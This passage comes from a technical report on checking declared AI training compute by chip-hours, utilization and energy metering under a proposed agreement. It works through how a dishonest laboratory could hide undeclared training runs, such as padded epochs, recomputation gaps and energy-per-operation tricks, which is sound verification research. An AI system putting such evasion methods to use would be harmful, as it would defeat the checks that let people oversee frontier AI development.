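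| Assumed utilization | Hours for the declared run | Hours left | Work possible in the hours left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.42 million | 0.58 million | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 40% | 1.07 million | 0.93 million | 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 50% | 0.85 million | 1.15 million | 6.4 × 10^23 FLOP |

All these figures are illustrative, and they come before any deduction for development work. At 20 per cent, the remainder would be slightly negative.

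Each percentage point of utilization corresponds to 2.25 × 10^22 FLOP on these chips, so an error of half a point could conceal a run above the MIRI draft's lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP. Nobody can estimate utilization that precisely from a description of the model. On a site of this size, the method can therefore reveal a hidden run comparable to the declared one, but it is too imprecise to enforce the lower threshold.

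The table's figures are also correct only if the verifier has guessed utilization correctly. If the verifier allows for 30 per cent and the laboratory actually reached 50, the verifier will find 0.58 million unexplained hours when the true number is 1.15 million. Padding the number of epochs can also make utilization look believable. With two real epochs instead of the declared four, the protein model used only 11 per cent of capacity. Very high values may also indicate padding. Twelve declared epochs would imply 64 per cent, slightly above the usual range, and anything over 100 per cent is impossible.

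Measuring the training speed would narrow the question. The laboratory's declaration implies 556 tokens per second per chip, whereas 40 per cent utilization would give about 1,040. The verifier could run the submitted code for a few steps on similar chips and see which figure is closer. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators may have to submit two versions of their code, one that is easy to inspect and one that runs at the original speed. An operator with something to hide would prefer to submit a slow version, so a verifier who measures 556 tokens per second still has to judge whether a competent team would have left the code that slow.

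### What published training runs imply

Published reports on language models show what utilization to expect over a whole training run, and the most useful disclose parameters, tokens and chip-hours together. One example is *Apertus* (2025), which describes a family of open models by ETH Zürich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. It gives 70 billion parameters, 15 trillion tokens and about 6 million hours on GH200 chips, which have about the same 16-bit peak as the H100. The 6ND rule gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which implies a utilization of 29 per cent. The paper's own compute figure, 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, implies 32 per cent. Both percentages are probably a little too high, because the paper describes the hours as an underestimate.

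The table compares utilization calculated from 6ND and total hours with the value derived from the developers' other figures. For the last two models, both from 2024, the calculation uses the parameters, tokens, hours and MFU that Meta and DeepSeek published.

| Run | Work by 6ND (FLOP) | Chip-hours | Implied utilization | From the developer's own compute, speed or MFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6 million | 29% | 32% |
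| Apertus 1.5 8B, continued training | 1.9 × 10^23 | 225,000 | 24% | 27% |
| Apertus 1.5 70B, continued training | 8.4 × 10^23 | 1.5 million | 16% | – |
| Olmo 3 32B, midtraining | 3.8 × 10^22 | 37,000 | 29% | – |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 30.8 million | 35% | 38–43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 2.8 million | 33% (16-bit peak), 17% (8-bit peak) | – |

For Llama 3.1, the average MFU implied by total chip-hours is lower than the MFU that Meta reported. Correcting for attention would raise the implied figure to 37 per cent and remove much of the difference. A lower average is normal because developers usually measure MFU while training is running well, whereas total hours also include interruptions and slow periods. A verifier who applied a developer's best MFU to every metered hour would find unexplained compute at almost any honest site.

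DeepSeek-V3 shows how the number format affects calculated utilization. It uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, largely in 8-bit format. *Olmo 3* (2025), on a family of open language models, cites a training cost of $5.576 million for DeepSeek-V3, based on hours on the H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections. At $2 an hour, this is 2.8 million hours. The implied utilization is reasonable relative to the chip's 16-bit peak but low relative to its 8-bit peak, and neither figure is quite right for a run that mixes formats.

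The Olmo team reports that it took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s to get from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished model. That is 1.4 million allocated chip-hours, including any idle time. Utilization can be calculated more closely for "midtraining", a second stage on selected data, in which two copies of the 32-billion-parameter model each processed 100 billion tokens on 512 chips. This stage took about a day and a half, including time to merge and evaluate the copies, so the 29 per cent in the table underestimates hardware utilization during training.

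The later Apertus models are a harder test. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki et al., 2026) describes further training of the two original models on text, images and sound, and reports a speed of 5,474 tokens per second per chip for one stage. This must be the speed of the 8-billion-parameter model, because the 70-billion one would need more than twice the chip's peak rate to reach it. At this speed, the smaller model would process its 4 trillion tokens in about 203,000 chip-hours, or 90 per cent of the reported 225,000, which is close enough that it could satisfy a verifier.

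The larger model fits less well, with an implied utilization about half that of the original Apertus 70B on the same architecture and supercomputer. At the original speed, 2 trillion tokens would have taken 0.8 million hours instead of 1.5 million. The extra 0.7 million hours could supply 7 × 10^23 FLOP, more than the invented laboratory's entire declared run. There are innocent explanations. Xu and colleagues extended the model to sequences of 262,144 tokens, at which attention adds a lot of computation that 6ND omits, and the hours may cover stages that the token count doesn't. Still, a project that publishes its data, code and training recipe would fail a strict comparison based on its headline figures.

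Utilization also depends on which hours the verifier counts. The Apertus 1.5 project had an allocation of 9 million chip-hours, and the two continued-training runs account for 19 per cent of it. Dividing the combined computation of these runs by the capacity of the full allocation gives a utilization of about 3 per cent, which does not measure how efficiently the models trained.

Most of these averages are between 24 and 37 per cent. Baker and colleagues say that training commonly reaches an MFU of about 50 per cent. That may be true of well-tuned code at full speed, but it looks high as an average over a long run. For the invented laboratory, 40 per cent is therefore a fairly strict assumption. A verifier might still choose it, because an operator who wanted to free up chip-hours would have a strong reason to use its chips more efficiently than average.

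### Scientific models may run slower

These figures are for language models, which engineers have spent years making faster. A scientific model may use the same chips much less efficiently. At 5 microseconds each, the 150,000 launches in an AlphaFold training step take at least 0.75 seconds. One training example of 256 residues needs roughly 9 × 10^13 FLOP, based on the profiler count for SimpleFold's comparison with AlphaFold2. An A100 could do this in 0.3 seconds at peak. If each chip handles one example per step, the launches would limit utilization to about 40 per cent, before any delay from memory or communication. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different setups. Engineers can also avoid much of the launch delay by merging operations or launching them in groups.

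A verifier who applied the usual language-model range to such a design could wrongly accuse an honest laboratory. A dishonest laboratory could benefit from the opposite mistake. If the verifier accepts a claim of 5 per cent utilization for a model that could reach 30 per cent, the laboratory can finish the declared run in a sixth of the allowed time and use the rest for undeclared work.

Baker and colleagues suggest starting with the best MFU known for similar workloads and clusters, then refining it with theoretical models of the hardware. An unusual scientific design may have few similar workloads, so timing the actual code is more useful. The invented laboratory's protein model, however, is a plain transformer with 20 billion parameters, so its large matrix multiplications should run about as efficiently as those of a language model of the same size.

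### Agreement within a factor of two

The hardware estimate and the parameter estimate usually agree fairly well. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 models in a database kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a spread of 0.68. They also cite earlier work in which the estimates differed by at most a factor of about two, even when the researchers had to guess some of the inputs.

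Agreement within a factor of two is reassuring for someone who wants to know roughly how much compute went into a published model, but less so for a verifier. At 40 per cent utilization, the hardware estimate for the invented laboratory is 9.0 × 10^23 FLOP, or 1.9 times the declared work. That is within a factor of two, but it leaves 4.2 × 10^23 FLOP unexplained. In general, a factor-of-two tolerance lets an operator hide a run as large as the one it declared.

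Erben and colleagues propose a much wider limit for the EU AI Act. They suggest that a regulator treat a gap of more than tenfold as implausible and therefore as evidence of non-compliance. They are outside experts, and their views don't bind the European Commission. A tenfold limit may be reasonable as a first check on paperwork, where a company might have used the wrong formula or left out a training phase. It is far too loose for finding hidden runs, because an operator could hide a run nine times the size of the declared one. For a declaration of 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, the hidden run could reach 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than four times the threshold in the MIRI ban.

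The invented laboratory could not exceed this limit. Even if its chips ran at their peak rate without interruption, they could do only 4.7 times the declared work, so the gap would stay below tenfold.

The hardware formula is an independent check only when the utilization comes from a source other than the operator, such as timing tests or comparable runs. Developers calculate MFU by dividing the work their model required by the capacity of the chips, so putting their MFU into the formula simply returns the compute they declared. If the laboratory reports an MFU of 21 per cent, for example, the formula gives the declared 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Erben and colleagues accept that comparing a provider's own figures can't detect fraudulent reporting, because direct confirmation would need access to the hardware.

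They also recommend using the harmonic mean of the two estimates as the official figure. For the laboratory, the mean is 6.3 × 10^23 FLOP at 40 per cent utilization. An average may be convenient for deciding which models fall under a regulation, but a verifier should keep the two estimates separate because it is trying to explain the gap between them.

### Three ways to do the accounting

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to compare metered chip use with declared work.

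| Option | What the verifier measures | What it accepts as explained |
|---|---|---|
| A. Assume efficient training | Active chip-hours | The hours that the declared work would take at a high MFU |
| B. Estimate executed operations | Operations, inferred from power and other physical readings | Declared operations, multiplied by an allowed ratio of HFU to MFU |
| C. Match physical signatures | Active chip-hours | The hours in which power draw or data traffic looks as the declared workload should |

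Option A is the calculation in the previous tables. If the verifier assumes 50 per cent utilization and the laboratory actually trained at 21 per cent, the laboratory can account for only 0.85 million of its 2 million hours. Baker and colleagues therefore advise the verifier to estimate what is achievable in practice and avoid a large overestimate. They also suggest that the verifier help slow operators improve their code, possibly with payment for the electricity they save by complying. Some governments may refuse to give a rival government this technical assistance. Baker and colleagues think the objection is manageable because training already commonly reaches half the theoretical maximum, which limits how much anyone could gain.

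Under Option B, the verifier tries to count the operations that the chips executed, so it doesn't have to guess how fast the laboratory trained. The main problem is then recomputation, because an operator could use the gap between executed and required operations for illicit computing, as Scher and Thiergart warn. If the laboratory claims that it repeated the full forward pass, the verifier should expect 6.4 × 10^23 executed operations instead of 4.8 × 10^23. If the laboratory actually kept the intermediate results in memory, it would have 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP available for another model, 16 times the MIRI threshold for monitoring, and the total would still match its declaration.

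The verifier can close this gap by making no allowance for recomputation, but then an honest laboratory that does recompute will appear to have hidden extra work equal to a third of what it declared. A rule could instead cap the ratio of executed to required operations, and operators would have to plan their training around that cap. Baker and colleagues warn that banning recomputation would make training considerably less efficient. A less drastic approach would be to check whether the declared model and batch size could have fitted in the chips' memory without recomputation. The problem mostly disappears during inference, because there is no backward pass and HFU normally equals MFU.

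A verifier can't simply apply both strict assumptions to a training run, because option A assumes that the operator has optimized MFU, which often involves recomputation, and the strictest version of option B assumes no recomputation.

Option C can be combined with option A or B. The verifier runs the declared workload on similar hardware that it controls, records how power and data traffic vary over time, and looks for the same pattern in the laboratory's readings. This could catch an operator who beats the assumed MFU in option A by changing the algorithm, since the change may also alter the pattern. But Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to compress the declared workload into fewer chip-hours and still reproduce its pattern in the remaining hours. They recommend testing whether this attack is feasible before relying on the method.

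## Estimating operations from energy use

A chip draws more power when it does more arithmetic, so electricity use gives the verifier some evidence of how much arithmetic the chips did, which chip-hours don't show. To estimate the number of operations, the verifier subtracts the electricity used for other purposes and divides the rest by the energy that one operation takes.

### From the site meter to the chip

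Large data centres already meter their electricity. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, considers this good enough today for coarse detection of large-scale computing, but found no published study of how often it would raise a false alarm. The main meter records everything that enters the site, including power that never reaches a computer. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) expresses the difference:

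$$\text{PUE} = \frac{\text{electricity used by the whole site}}{\text{electricity used by the computing equipment}}$$

A site with a PUE of 1.2 draws 1.2 kilowatt-hours for every kilowatt-hour that its servers, storage and network use. Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models*, attribute the extra 0.2 kilowatt-hours to cooling, pumps, external fans and losses in power distribution.

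PUE varies between sites. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) assumed 1.1 for the largest cloud companies and 1.25 for everyone else. *A Holistic Assessment of the Carbon Footprint of Noor* (2026), on an Arabic language model, gives 1.35 for one of the project's data centres and 1.5 for another. If a verifier has only the site meter and an operator with a true PUE of 1.1 declares 1.5, 27 per cent of the computing energy will look like cooling. The ratio also changes with the weather and the load, so a yearly average may be wrong for a six-week run. Metering the computing equipment directly is safer.

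A meter at the server's plug measures much more than the power used by the AI chips. Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, connected a laboratory power meter to a server with four H100s and compared its readings with those from sensors built into the AI chips, ordinary processors and memory. The idle server drew 783 watts that none of these sensors recorded. The gap rose to 941 watts, or about 235 watts per AI chip, when a stress test loaded the processors and memory. Fans use some of this power, and the power supplies lose some as heat. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) puts the efficiency of the power-supply chain at 90 per cent and the power draw of an idle H100 at about 100 watts, a seventh of the chip's 700-watt rating.

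| Meter position | What the reading includes | What the verifier has to subtract |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Cooling, power distribution, lighting and all computing equipment | Everything except the chips' active power |
| Rack or server | AI chips, ordinary processors, memory, fans, power-supply losses, and any network switches on the same supply | Server overhead and idle chip power |
| Accelerator board | AI chip, its memory and the board's own power conversion | Idle power and memory traffic |
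| Chip supply line | The processor itself, sometimes together with others on the same line | Idle power and any other processors |

A meter close to the chip picks up less energy use from other equipment, so less has to be subtracted. But it also gives the operator more control over the reading, because data from a sensor on the accelerator board passes through software on the operator's own machine.

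### The estimator and its constants

The calculation itself is short:

$$C = \frac{E_{\text{measured}} - E_{\text{overhead}}}{e}$$

C is the number of operations the chips executed, including any recomputation. The two energies are in joules, and e is the energy per operation. Overhead energy is usually a constant power multiplied by the length of the run.

The verifier finds the constants by running jobs of known size on the same kind of chip. Suppose that a chip draws 250 watts when it performs 100 trillion operations a second and 310 watts when it performs 150 trillion (invented figures). The extra 50 trillion operations take 60 joules, so each takes 1.2 picojoules, or trillionths of a joule. At the lower speed, arithmetic accounts for 120 watts, which leaves 130 watts of overhead. If the chip later draws 280 watts on an unknown job, the verifier estimates that it is performing 125 trillion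 operations a second.

Real measurements don't fall exactly on a line, so the verifier has to measure many jobs and choose the constants that fit them best. The jobs also have to run at different speeds. If every job ran at 100 trillion operations a second and drew 250 watts, 2.5 picojoules per operation with no overhead would fit the data as well as 1.2 picojoules per operation with 130 watts of overhead.

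The power a machine draws when idle can be a very poor estimate of its overhead during training. In *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024) trained an image classifier on a server with eight H100s, first with 512 images per training step and then with 4,096. Both runs made 200 passes over the same images, so they needed the same arithmetic, but the first used 123 kilowatt-hours and the second only 30.

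The idle server drew 1.86 kilowatts. Subtracting that power for the length of each run leaves 73 kilowatt-hours for the slower run and 20 for the faster one, so a verifier who calibrated on the faster run would overestimate the slower run's operations by a factor of 3.6. The two runs give the same energy per operation only if the overhead was about 4.3 kilowatts, more than twice the idle draw. Presumably a chip waiting for data mid-job draws much more power than a chip with no job.

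The energy per operation can also change on the same chip. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli et al., 2026) describes a setting on the GH200 modules used for Apertus that moves power from memory to the processor cores, which increased tokens per second within the same power limit. A verifier who calibrated with the default setting would underestimate the work done after the change.

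### What H100 power readings look like

Latif and colleagues also trained a 13-billion-parameter language model and ran stress tests on the same server. The table gives utilization as monitoring software displays it, not as a share of the peak rate.

| Workload | Chip utilization | Server power | Server power per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | – | 1.86 kW | 233 W |
| Image classifier, small batch | 36% | 4.68 kW | 585 W |
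| Image classifier, large batch | 77% | 6.26 kW | 783 W |
| Llama 2 13B | 93% | 7.92 kW | 990 W |
| Stress test, AI chips only | 100% | 7.97 kW | 996 W |
| Stress test with ordinary processors | 100% | 8.43 kW | 1,054 W |

Power rises with utilization only until the chip nears its power limit. The stress test on the AI chips did nothing but multiply matrices and probably executed many more operations per second than the language model, yet it drew less than 1 per cent more power. A chip at its power limit can't draw more, so if it executes more operations per second, it must use less energy on each one.

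Newkirk and colleagues combined these measurements with published benchmark results and fitted a curve that levels off as the work increases:

$$P = P_{\text{idle}} + \beta\,\frac{\log x}{\alpha + \log x}$$

Here x is the number of operations per training step on each server, and α and β are fitted constants. The model predicted server power with an average error of 11.4 per cent, compared with 27 to 37 per cent for estimates from the manufacturer's power rating. Predicting power from operations is useful for planning power supplies, but a verifier has to estimate operations from power. Where the curve is nearly flat, a small error in power causes a large error in the estimated number of operations.

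The units also do not match, because operations per step do not indicate how many steps the server completed each second. Two benchmark runs of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model had the same calculated work per step on each server but averaged 5.91 and 7.73 kilowatts. Both runs lasted less than six minutes, so startup may account for some of the difference.

Scientific models can draw far less power per chip than language models. *Energy Consumption in Parallel Neural Network Training* (2025) reports energy and chip-hours for FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts the weather. These figures imply 263 to 282 watts per H100. With the same total batch size, training took 116 kilowatt-hours on four H100s and 145 on sixteen, so an estimator calibrated on the smaller setup could overstate the work on the larger one by about a quarter. For an exempt scientific project, the verifier should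 calibrate with the declared model on a similar number of chips, rather than with a typical language model.

### Tests on workloads of known size

In 2026, a researcher tested this kind of estimator on two small machines. The first was a Jetson Orin Nano, a single-board computer with a maximum draw of 25 watts. The workloads were 26 versions of a program that trains a small transformer, and 21 of them kept the graphics processor busy at least 80 per cent of the time. The researcher calibrated the estimator on 14 of these 21 and tested it on the other seven, then repeated this for 200 random splits.

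The average error was 4.5 per cent, and overestimates and underestimates nearly cancelled out. But 59 per cent of the splits contained at least one workload with an error above 10 per cent.

The second machine had two NVIDIA V100s, data-centre chips that companies once used to train leading models. The researcher tried 91 configurations and kept the 88 that passed the same 80 per cent test. These had 3 to 32 layers, model widths of 512 to 2,048 and sequences of 128 to 4,096 tokens, all in 16-bit format. Each chip held a full copy of the model, and the two exchanged their results after every step. The machine ran every configuration ten times. PyTorch's FLOP counter supplied the true number of operations.

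The estimator had no access to the training code. It used the power reading from each board, the share of time that each chip's memory was active, and the amount of data passed between chips. The full formula subtracted idle power, a fixed overhead, and the energy used for memory traffic and for data on the link. The researcher fitted the constants on two thirds of the configurations and tested them on the remaining third, again over 200 random splits.

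| Estimator | Median error on held-out workloads |
|---|---|
| Power, memory activity and link traffic | 15.1% |
| Power and memory activity | 15.1% |
| Power alone | 12.9% |
| Small neural network using all three signals | 10.4% |

The additional signals made the linear formula worse, possibly because memory activity measures only how often the memory was busy, not how much data it moved. The neural network had two hidden layers of 32 units and took as input the same signals, the length of the run and several ratios between these quantities. It did equally well whether it estimated the operations directly or corrected the power-only estimate. Since it used all three signals, its lower error doesn't show that power alone is enough.

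The median error was 10.4 per cent, so half the workloads had larger errors. The estimates were medians over repeated runs, so the remaining errors are probably specific to particular configurations, and measuring a configuration for longer would not remove its error.

The researcher then ran workloads built to mislead the estimator. These raised the median error to about 25 per cent, and in the worst case the estimate was 41 per cent too low. The same person designed both the estimator and the attacks, so an independent opponent might cause larger errors.

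For the invented laboratory, an error of 10.4 per cent on the declared 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP is about 5 × 10^22 FLOP, or five times the lower threshold in the MIRI draft. If the energy-based estimate were 41 per cent too low but matched the declaration exactly, the laboratory would actually have used 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. Even so, an error of 25 per cent is much smaller than the uncertainty in utilization. If these results carried over to a large data centre, energy use would give a clearly better estimate than chip-hours alone.

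The experiment used two V100s, which are several generations old and had none of the network traffic or failures of a large cluster. The workloads were all variations of a single program that trained on random tokens. Training on real data could use a different amount of energy, because the values in a calculation affect its power draw. The 80 per cent test also excluded the kind of inefficient run that caused problems in the image-classifier example. The readings came from sensors on the boards, which a verifier might not be able to trust. The experiment shows that the method can work when the operator cooperates, but its error figures shouldn't be used in an agreement.

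### Accuracy of the meters

External meters are accurate enough for this purpose. Kocher and colleagues used one with an error of 0.07 per cent of the reading plus 0.04 per cent of the measuring range. The sensors on NVIDIA's boards are less accurate. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, studied more than 70 NVIDIA graphics chips and checked those in their own laboratory against an external meter. Most readings were within 5 per cent, or 35 watts on a 700-watt chip, whereas the accuracy given in NVIDIA's documentation is 5 watts.

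The errors differed from card to card, but each card's errors were nearly linear, so a verifier could correct each sensor after comparing it with an accurate meter. Across 2,000 chips, random errors would also largely cancel, but a bias shared by all the sensors would remain.

The power sensors on some GPUs also measure only part of the running time. The A100's sensor averages power over 25 milliseconds, then measures nothing for the next 75. When Yang and colleagues ran a load on an A100 that switched between high and low power every 100 milliseconds, repeated energy measurements had a standard deviation of up to 30 per cent. The V100's sensor measures power for half of each 20-millisecond cycle, but the 2026 experiment read it only twice a second, so the readings covered about 2 per cent of the running time.

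Sparse samples cause less error in long runs because they eventually cover every stage of the workload. When Kocher and colleagues trained 500 small image models, the correlation between the chip's readings and the external meter's was only 0.64 for single epochs of about 12 seconds, but 0.99 for complete training runs. They traced the low correlation to the software tool that collected the readings, and a more direct method gave 0.99 even for single epochs.

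For a run that lasts weeks, a properly checked meter should therefore contribute much less error than the constants in the estimator.

### Disclosed training energy

Few developers publish both energy use and chip-hours, and many of those who do have not measured the energy. For the Olmo 3 language models, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured the power of each H100 several times a second. They multiplied it by 1.74 to cover the rest of the computing equipment and applied a PUE of 1.2. Dividing energy by chip-hours gives an average power per chip that a verifier can compare with the hardware's limits.

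| Run | Disclosed energy | Chip-hours | Average per chip | Source of the energy figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B base | 1,515 MWh | 1.12 million | 1,351 W at site level, 647 W at the chip | Measured chip power, scaled up |
| Olmo 3 7B base | 315 MWh | 247,000 | 1,279 W at site level, 613 W at the chip | Measured chip power, scaled up |
| Apertus 70B | 5,000 MWh | 6 million | 833 W | Assumed power |
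| Apertus 1.5, logged runs | 1,100 MWh | 2 million | 550 W | Assumed power |

The figures for the two Olmo models agree well, with chip power at 88 to 92 per cent of the H100's rating. The 32-billion-parameter model also fits the schedule reported in *Olmo 3* of 1,024 chips over 56 days. Its base training and reasoning stages took 1.22 million chip-hours, or 88 per cent of the time available, which leaves some room for evaluation and interruptions.

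The site-level figure is less certain because it relies on the factor of 1.74, a general estimate from Epoch AI that nobody measured at the Olmo site. Before the PUE is applied, the figure is 1,126 watts of computing equipment per chip, 14 per cent more than the 990 watts Latif and colleagues measured for a language model. Network and storage equipment could explain the difference, since their meter covered only one server.

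The 5 gigawatt-hours and 6 million module-hours reported for Apertus are inconsistent. Dividing the energy by the hours gives an average of 833 watts per module, which is impossible because the project limited each module to 660 watts. *Apertus* assumed 560 watts per module, and at that rate 6 million hours would use only 3.4 gigawatt-hours. The reported 5 gigawatt-hours matches 4,096 modules running at 560 watts for 90 days, the paper's estimate of how long the training would take on a well-prepared system. *Apertus 1.5* uses the same 560 watts for the later models, so dividing their energy by their hours just gives the assumed wattage again, apart from rounding.

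Energy data for individual jobs is more useful. *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B* (2024), a paper on two legal language models, reports 65,480 kilowatt-hours for more than 160,000 chip-hours on AMD's MI250X. That averages at most 409 watts per chip, compared with a rating of 560 watts, so a verifier who used the rating for every hour would have overestimated the energy considerably. Power per four-chip server ranged from 600 to 2,500 watts between jobs.

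Older disclosures often assumed that chips ran at full power throughout training. Meta's reports on its Llama models did this, according to Morrison and colleagues. Ansari cites energy use of about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day for BLOOM, an open language model from 2022. BLOOM trained on 384 A100s, so the average was 391 watts per chip. The A100 is rated at 400 watts, so if the chips ran near full power, this figure leaves almost nothing for the rest of the server.

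The energy figure for Noor would be even less useful as a check. The project trained four models with a total of 23.9 billion parameters, each on 150 billion tokens. By the 6ND rule, this takes 2.2 × 10^22 FLOP, or about 60,000 chip-hours at the reported speed of 100 trillion operations a second. Multiplying those hours by the rated power of the chips and a share of the ordinary processors, and then by the PUE of 1.5, gives about 42 megawatt-hours, close to the 41.6 the paper reports. The reported energy therefore appears to have been calculated from the declared model and data sizes, so a verifier who converted it back into operations would only recover the count those sizes imply.

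## How much hidden computation an energy reading leaves possible

The V100 experiment worked because the operator cooperated. An operator with something to hide can change how much energy each operation takes, so the verifier has to allow for every setting the operator might have used. Baker and colleagues warned that working out how many operations a chip performs per joule is not straightforward. They suggested, as one approach, assuming that the operator runs its chips for maximum useful speed. This assumption probably holds for an honest laboratory, but a dishonest one might have reasons to run its chips differently.

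Kimpson and colleagues drop this assumption. In their analysis, a perfect meter outside the chips records the total energy, while the operator controls the data, the number formats, the clock speed and the idle time. They calculate how much undeclared work could run alongside the declared work without raising the total above what the declared work alone might have used. They express this amount, β, as a share of the machine's capacity, meaning the operations it could do at its peak rate in the declared number format. If β is 0.5, the energy reading cannot rule out hidden work equal to half that capacity.

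### Why one energy total fits many amounts of work

Suppose the arithmetic on a chip uses one kilowatt-hour, or 3.6 million joules. The chip could have performed 3.6 × 10^18 operations at 1 picojoule each, or half as many at 2 picojoules each, and the meter reading would be the same.

The energy per operation varies because a chip uses most of its active power to switch tiny circuits on and off. Kimpson and colleagues write it as a product of four factors:

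$$r = \kappa \times \alpha \times C_{\text{eff}} \times V^2$$

Here r is the energy per operation, κ depends on the number format, α is the share of the circuit that switches, C_eff grows with the distance that data travels, and V is the supply voltage. Clock speed is not in the formula because a chip that runs twice as fast at the same voltage draws twice the switching power but also performs twice as many operations per second.

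Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy an A100 used to multiply 2,048 × 2,048 matrices. They tried 60 combinations of five number formats, two memory arrangements and six kinds of data. Every multiplication took the same number of operations, so differences in energy came from these settings.

| Cause | Costliest setting ÷ cheapest | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | 13.5 | Measured |
| Data values | 1.88 | Measured |
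| Memory locality | 1.04 | Measured |
| Voltage | about 1.5 | Assumed |

The combination that used the least energy, 8-bit integers that were all zero, took 0.786 picojoules per operation. The one that used the most, 32-bit numbers chosen to make the circuits switch a lot, took 19.5 picojoules, or about 25 times as much. Multiplying the three measured factors gives 26.5, which is close to that ratio, so the causes act almost independently.

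**Number format.** Shorter numbers need smaller multiplying circuits. The A100 does ordinary 32-bit arithmetic on general-purpose units and the other formats on dedicated matrix units, which use far less energy per operation. For 16-bit numbers, *TokenJoule* gives 12.97 picojoules on the general-purpose units and 0.70 on the matrix units, so the type of circuit may explain much of the factor of 13.5. If the verifier can confirm the declared format, this factor no longer applies. The 16-bit combinations ranged only from 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules.

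A chip's power draw depends partly on the data it processes, because a circuit that receives the same number twice in a row has little to switch. In *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022) multiplied large matrices of 64-bit numbers on an A100. The chip drew 239 watts when every entry in a matrix was the same and 398 watts when the entries were random. Random entries also made the chip about 4 per cent slower, so each operation took about 1.7 times as much energy. The power depended more on how much the values changed from one row or column to the next than on the values themselves. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) reviews further evidence, including tests by Gregersen and colleagues in which the data changed power by nearly 40 per cent. They repeated some of these tests on the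 H100.

Memory locality affects energy use because fetching data from the chip's main memory takes more energy than reusing data stored nearby. The effect was small in these tests because multiplying matrices of this size takes about 1,000 operations per byte of input. At *TokenJoule*'s figure of 105 picojoules per byte, fetching the input adds about 0.1 picojoules per operation. A program that did only 50 operations per byte would use an extra 2.1 picojoules per operation, roughly doubling the total. Kimpson and colleagues expect this factor to vary more with the type of workload than the others, which is a concern for scientific models that do little arithmetic on each number they fetch.

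**Voltage.** Kimpson and colleagues could not set the clock speed on the cluster they used, and the chip kept it between 1,335 and 1,410 megahertz. According to *A principled approach for energy-efficient training via phase-aware GPU frequency tuning* (2026), the A100 has 80 clock settings from 210 to 1,410 megahertz, so the tests covered only the top of the range. The factor of 1.5 comes from assuming that the voltage can vary by about 10 per cent either way.

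Other measurements make the figure of 1.5 plausible. *Going green* (Schoonhoven, Veenboer and colleagues, 2022) reports that the voltage of a 250-watt version of the A100 was constant up to about 72 per cent of the top clock speed and then rose. In its matrix multiplication tests, running 27.5 per cent slower gave 50.9 per cent more operations per joule. For six radio-astronomy programs on the same chip, a more efficient clock setting raised the work per joule by 49 to 114 per cent. These gains include the effect on overhead power, and the matrix tests also varied the program, so they don't isolate the effect of voltage, but they give no reason to think that 1.5 is too high. *Joule is FLOP* (2026) describes a voltage curve of the same shape on the much newer B200, so the problem is not specific to the A100.

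### The energy limit and the capacity limit

The total energy has three parts:

$$E = r_{\text{dec}}C_{\text{dec}} + r_{\text{cov}}C_{\text{cov}} + E_0$$

C_dec is the number of declared operations and C_cov the number of hidden (covert) ones. Each r is the average energy per operation for that kind of work, declared or hidden, and E₀ is the overhead energy. Kimpson and colleagues count executed operations, so C_dec includes any recomputation.

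The verifier knows E and C_dec but has only a range for the energy per declared operation and for the overhead. Hidden work can only add energy, so a reading is suspicious if it is higher than any honest run could have produced. An honest run uses the most energy when its operations cost the maximum, r_hi, and its overhead is also at its maximum. The verifier therefore has no grounds for an accusation as long as

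$$E \le r_{\text{hi}}C_{\text{dec}} + E_{0,\text{hi}}$$

If the declared work in fact cost the minimum, r_lo, with the overhead at its minimum too, the run used less energy than the verifier had to allow for. The unused allowance is

$$(r_{\text{hi}} - r_{\text{lo}})\,C_{\text{dec}} + \Delta E_0$$

where ΔE₀ is the difference between the highest and lowest overhead. Dividing this energy by the lowest possible cost of a hidden operation, r_cov,lo, gives the most hidden operations it could pay for. Kimpson and colleagues then divide by the chip's capacity, C_max:

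$$\beta_{\text{energy}} = h \times \frac{r_{\text{hi}} - r_{\text{lo}}}{r_{\text{cov,lo}}} + \frac{\Delta E_0}{r_{\text{cov,lo}}\,C_{\text{max}}}$$

Here, h is C_dec ÷ C_max, the share of capacity that the declared work uses. The first term grows with h because each declared operation adds to the uncertainty about how much energy an honest run would use. The second term comes from the overhead and doesn't depend on the amount of declared work.

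The hidden work also needs time on the chip. Even at peak rate, the declared work takes up a share h of the time, which leaves 1 − h. More hidden operations fit into that time if they use a faster number format, so the capacity limit is

$$\beta_{\text{capacity}} = (1 - h)\,\gamma$$

where γ is the peak rate in the hidden format divided by the peak rate in the declared one. An A100 can do up to 624 trillion 8-bit integer operations a second, compared with 312 trillion in 16-bit format, so γ is 2 if the hidden work uses 8-bit integers and the declared work 16-bit numbers. Hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so β is the smaller of the two. It can be greater than 1 because it measures 8-bit operations against a 16-bit capacity.

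### The worst case on an A100

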